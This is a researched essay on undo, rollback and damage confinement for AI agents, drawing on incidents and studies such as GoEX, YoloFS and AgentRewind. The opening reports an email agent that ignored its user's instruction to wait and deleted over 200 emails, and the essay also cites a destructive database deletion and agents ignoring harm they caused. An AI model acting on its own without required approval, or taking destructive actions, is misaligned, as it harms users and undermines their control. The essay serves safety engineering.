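Two months earlier, an agent had acted without the approval its user had told it to wait for. The user, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was using OpenClaw to sort her email. TechBriefly (2026) quotes her instruction to suggest what it would archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". This worked for weeks on a test inbox. When she connected her main inbox, the agent deleted more than 200 emails. Yue messaged it to stop, as shown in screenshots she posted (Krebs on Security, 2026), but she had to run to the computer to halt it.

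Her main inbox was much larger, and Dataconomy reports that this set off a process that removed her instruction. Agents often shorten the record of a long session to fit the model's limited working memory, and an instruction can get lost when they do. The agent apologised and promised that it wouldn't happen again, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, but that promise could presumably be lost in the same way. The story is based on Yue's own posts.

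There have been other cases like the PocketOS deletion. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. The model ignored an instruction in 38 of them, and in 28 the instruction had dropped out of its working memory. A request to wait is therefore unreliable if it exists only as text in a conversation. Software outside the model has to enforce the pause or make the action safe enough not to need one.

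### GoEX and the argument for undo

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, proposed letting the agent act and having the user judge the result. They argued that people usually find it easier to check an outcome than the code that will produce it. This approach is safe only if the user can reverse a bad outcome or limit the damage. GoEX, a program that carries out a model's actions, was an attempt to make both possible.

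GoEX offers two methods for *undo*. In the first, the model or the developer supplies an action that reverses each original one, such as deleting a Slack message the agent has just posted. Models can get the reversal wrong, so for files and databases GoEX can first try both actions on a copy. In the second, GoEX keeps the earlier state so that it can restore it exactly. It does this by waiting for the user's approval before committing a database change, or by saving files in a version control system. This method is more dependable but slower, and other users of the database may have to wait.

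*Damage confinement* is for actions that can't be reversed. Patil and colleagues give the example of email, which nobody can unsend once a short time has passed. A user might let an agent read email but not send it. GoEX also looked for the names of services in the user's request and released only the matching credentials, so a request about Slack didn't give the agent access to a bank account. This would have given PocketOS limited protection. If the job had mentioned Railway, GoEX would have released the Railway token, which could delete anything in the account.

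Interface designers have long preferred undo to warnings. A warning interrupts the user every time, including the many times when nothing is wrong, and it appears before they can see the result. Suppose a user deletes 100 files, two of them by mistake, and has to respond to a warning for each one. If they catch mistakes as rarely as Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, about one time in seven, they will probably still lose both files. With undo, they can delete all 100 without interruption and then restore the two, provided they notice that the files are missing.

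The case for undo is stronger for agents, because their approval prompts often show commands whose effects the user can't predict. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. A list of the files that changed is much easier to judge.

### What newer systems have recovered

Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that produces such a list. The agent appears to edit the user's real files, but YoloFS stores every change separately and leaves the originals alone until the user accepts them. It also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent what the command did. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the agents kept the changes because they looked like part of the job, but the user could still reject them at the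 end. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, the same as without YoloFS, and needed less input from the user.

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, let an agent return to an earlier point when it was stuck. Their system restores the agent's files and its conversation together, then adds a note about what went wrong. They tested it with GPT-5.4 on 82 long engineering tasks, and also removed one part at a time:

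| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Without restoring the files | 43.9% |
| Without restoring the conversation | 65.9% |
| Without the note | 51.2% |

Undoing only part of what happened can do harm. Restoring the conversation but not the files was worse than not rewinding at all, presumably because the agent no longer remembered the changes that were still in the files.

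In one task, run with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the agent had to repair a software library without changing six deliberately broken test files. It ran a command with a wrong setting and overwrote them. With AgentRewind, it went back to the moment before that command, kept its earlier repairs and finished the job. Without rewinding, it tried to recreate the broken files but couldn't match the originals. Restarting the task restored the files but lost the repairs.

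Zhuang and colleagues also tried having a second model review each action in advance and reject unsafe ones. With GPT-5.4, this method led to far fewer completed tasks than rewinding did, and fewer than using no safeguard. But they measured completed tasks, so their results don't reflect any harm the reviewer prevented by correctly blocking dangerous commands.

STRATUS, a 2025 system of agents that repair faults in cloud services, has a separate undo agent. According to *POLAR* (2026), this agent keeps a stack of the actions taken so it can reverse them if a severity measure shows that the repair has made things worse.

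The trigger for an undo matters as much as the mechanism. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) describes a system that saves a snapshot before a risky command, restores it if the command reports an error, and discards it if the command succeeds. Even if this system had covered Railway's servers, it wouldn't have rescued PocketOS, because the deletion succeeded without an error.

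#### Undo in everyday use

Results outside the laboratory look much worse. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) collected 128 public reports of people relying on a recovery feature in coding agents and similar software. Only 19 described a full recovery, 54 a partial one, and 45 a failure. Rollback fully succeeded in one of 15 reports. When one user of the coding agent Aider ran its undo command on a bad edit, the command also erased their own unsaved work. Another agent, Kilo Code, reversed the main agent's edits but not those of its helper agents.

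These aren't failure rates, since most of the reports come from public bug trackers and people rarely file a bug when undo works. Comparing the features is more informative. Logs were the only feature with no outright failures, and seven of the 25 reports about them ended in full recovery because someone used the log to work out what had happened and repair the damage. This is the best evidence that reporting an action afterwards has some value, even when the report can't reverse anything.

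### Railway's 48-hour delay

Railway responded to the PocketOS deletion by giving its API the same 48-hour delay as its website and by delaying the deletion of backups. Abdelwahab sums up the approach as making destructive actions slow and recoverable ones fast.

The gap had already affected another customer, who lost a volume on 13 April. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee explained that the 48-hour undo period applied only to deletions made on the website, and that deletions through the API, which programs used, were immediate and permanent.

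In a later case under the new arrangement, a user who had kept repeating the delete command complained in meirelon's *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that Railway reported success but the volumes were still there. Railway replied that the deletion had gone through, that the volume was in its 48-hour window, and that it had emailed a link for restoring it. If the user had deleted the volume by mistake, they could still have saved it. But they had evidently missed or misunderstood the email, which suggests that an undo may not work if it depends on someone reading an email.

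The delay also causes problems. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a user couldn't reinstall a service because the deleted volume still counted towards their storage limit, and Railway offered no way to remove it sooner. That is a minor problem compared with losing a database, but the delay affects everyone who meant to delete something.

Two days may also be too short. PocketOS lost its database on a Friday afternoon, and its customers needed the data on Saturday, so somebody was bound to notice. If an agent had deleted an archive that same afternoon and nobody had opened it until Monday morning, the window would already have closed on Sunday.

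### Effects that stay in the world

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, call an action fully restorable only if someone saved the earlier state, the person affected can restore it without help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. The PocketOS deletion met only the first condition. Crane needed Railway to recover the data, and the rental firms had already spent a day without it.

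Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents can use into five classes. Of the 203 that change anything, they rated 31 fully restorable and 115 irreversible. These ratings are drafts. When one of them reviewed 148 of the ratings with help from an AI, he agreed with about half and rated most of the others harder to undo. The share rated irreversible is far higher than the 0.8% of actions that Anthropic found irreversible, but Anthropic counted actions agents took, while Waghmare and Sufi counted the tools available to them.

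Sent messages, payments and disclosures are the hardest actions to undo. A refund doesn't recover lost time, and someone who has read a confidential file still knows what it said. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents' memory, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and reports that undoing effects on outside systems is even rarer. None of the 38 products and runtimes that Hapuarachchi examined could reverse an agent's actions on outside systems by taking opposite actions.

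Sometimes the agent doesn't know whether there is anything to undo. If it sends a payment and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, it can't tell whether the payment went through. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) recreated this problem with two small language models. When the agents tried again, they duplicated the action in 53% of trials. Adding a unique label to each request, so that the receiving system could recognise a repeat, raised correct recovery from 65% to 100% for wire transfers. But the labels work only where the receiving system supports them, and across all the tasks 45% of trials still produced a duplicate.

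#### Restoring too much

A file can be hard to restore once someone else has worked on it, even if nobody outside has seen it. In a test by Waghmare and Sufi, an agent edited a file, someone else edited it afterwards, and a program then restored the agent's snapshot. This removed the agent's mistake but erased the other person's work in all eight cases. A program that merged the versions instead preserved the later work in all eight. It removed the agent's edit in the four cases where the two edits were in different paragraphs, and left the file unchanged where they overlapped.

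Long tasks are harder to undo. An agent may edit files, add records to a database and call a web service, and *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) points out that each of these systems keeps its own versions, if it keeps any. When several agents share the same data, reversing one agent's work must not reverse another's.

#### Fewer questions, or the same number?

Waghmare and Sufi tested whether agents could ask for approval less often by taking into account how easily someone can undo each action. On 1,209 recorded runs in which nothing was wrong, a rule that did this would have asked 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a rule that only separated reading from writing. It probably didn't help because so few of the actions had an undo. YoloFS did reduce interruptions, because it made changes reversible instead of just classifying them.

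It still asks before an agent opens sensitive files, such as those that hold passwords, because restoring a snapshot can't undo the exposure of a secret. This division of work between the software and the user seems right. If software can hold back or reverse most changes, the user gets far fewer questions and may read the remaining ones, about payments, messages and private data, more carefully.

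### Noticing in time

As in the LookOut comparison, being able to undo an action only helps if someone notices the problem. Among the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether users had noticed the harm, 83% of users noticed immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% didn't know about it. Users are more likely to report harm they notice, so the true share of unnoticed harm is probably higher. The agents noticed harm much less often. In 68% of the cases where their reaction was known, they carried on as if nothing had happened.

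AgentRewind's results depend on unusually good error detection. After every attempt, a checking program reported the first requirement the agent had failed. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that their system relies on outside checks like these. Most users don't have a program that can check whether the work was done correctly.

Both the agent and the user are especially likely to miss a mistaken instruction. People notice a deleted database as soon as they look for it, but an agent that follows a mistaken instruction produces exactly what the user asked for, so it has as little reason to undo its work as the agents had in the three YoloFS tasks where the damage looked like part of the job.

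Suppose an agent puts 400 reminders dated 31 April in an outbox and holds them for two days. The user can cancel the reminders during that time, but they typed the date and may not notice that it's wrong. Unless the agent points out that April has 30 days, the reminders will probably go out two days late with the wrong date.
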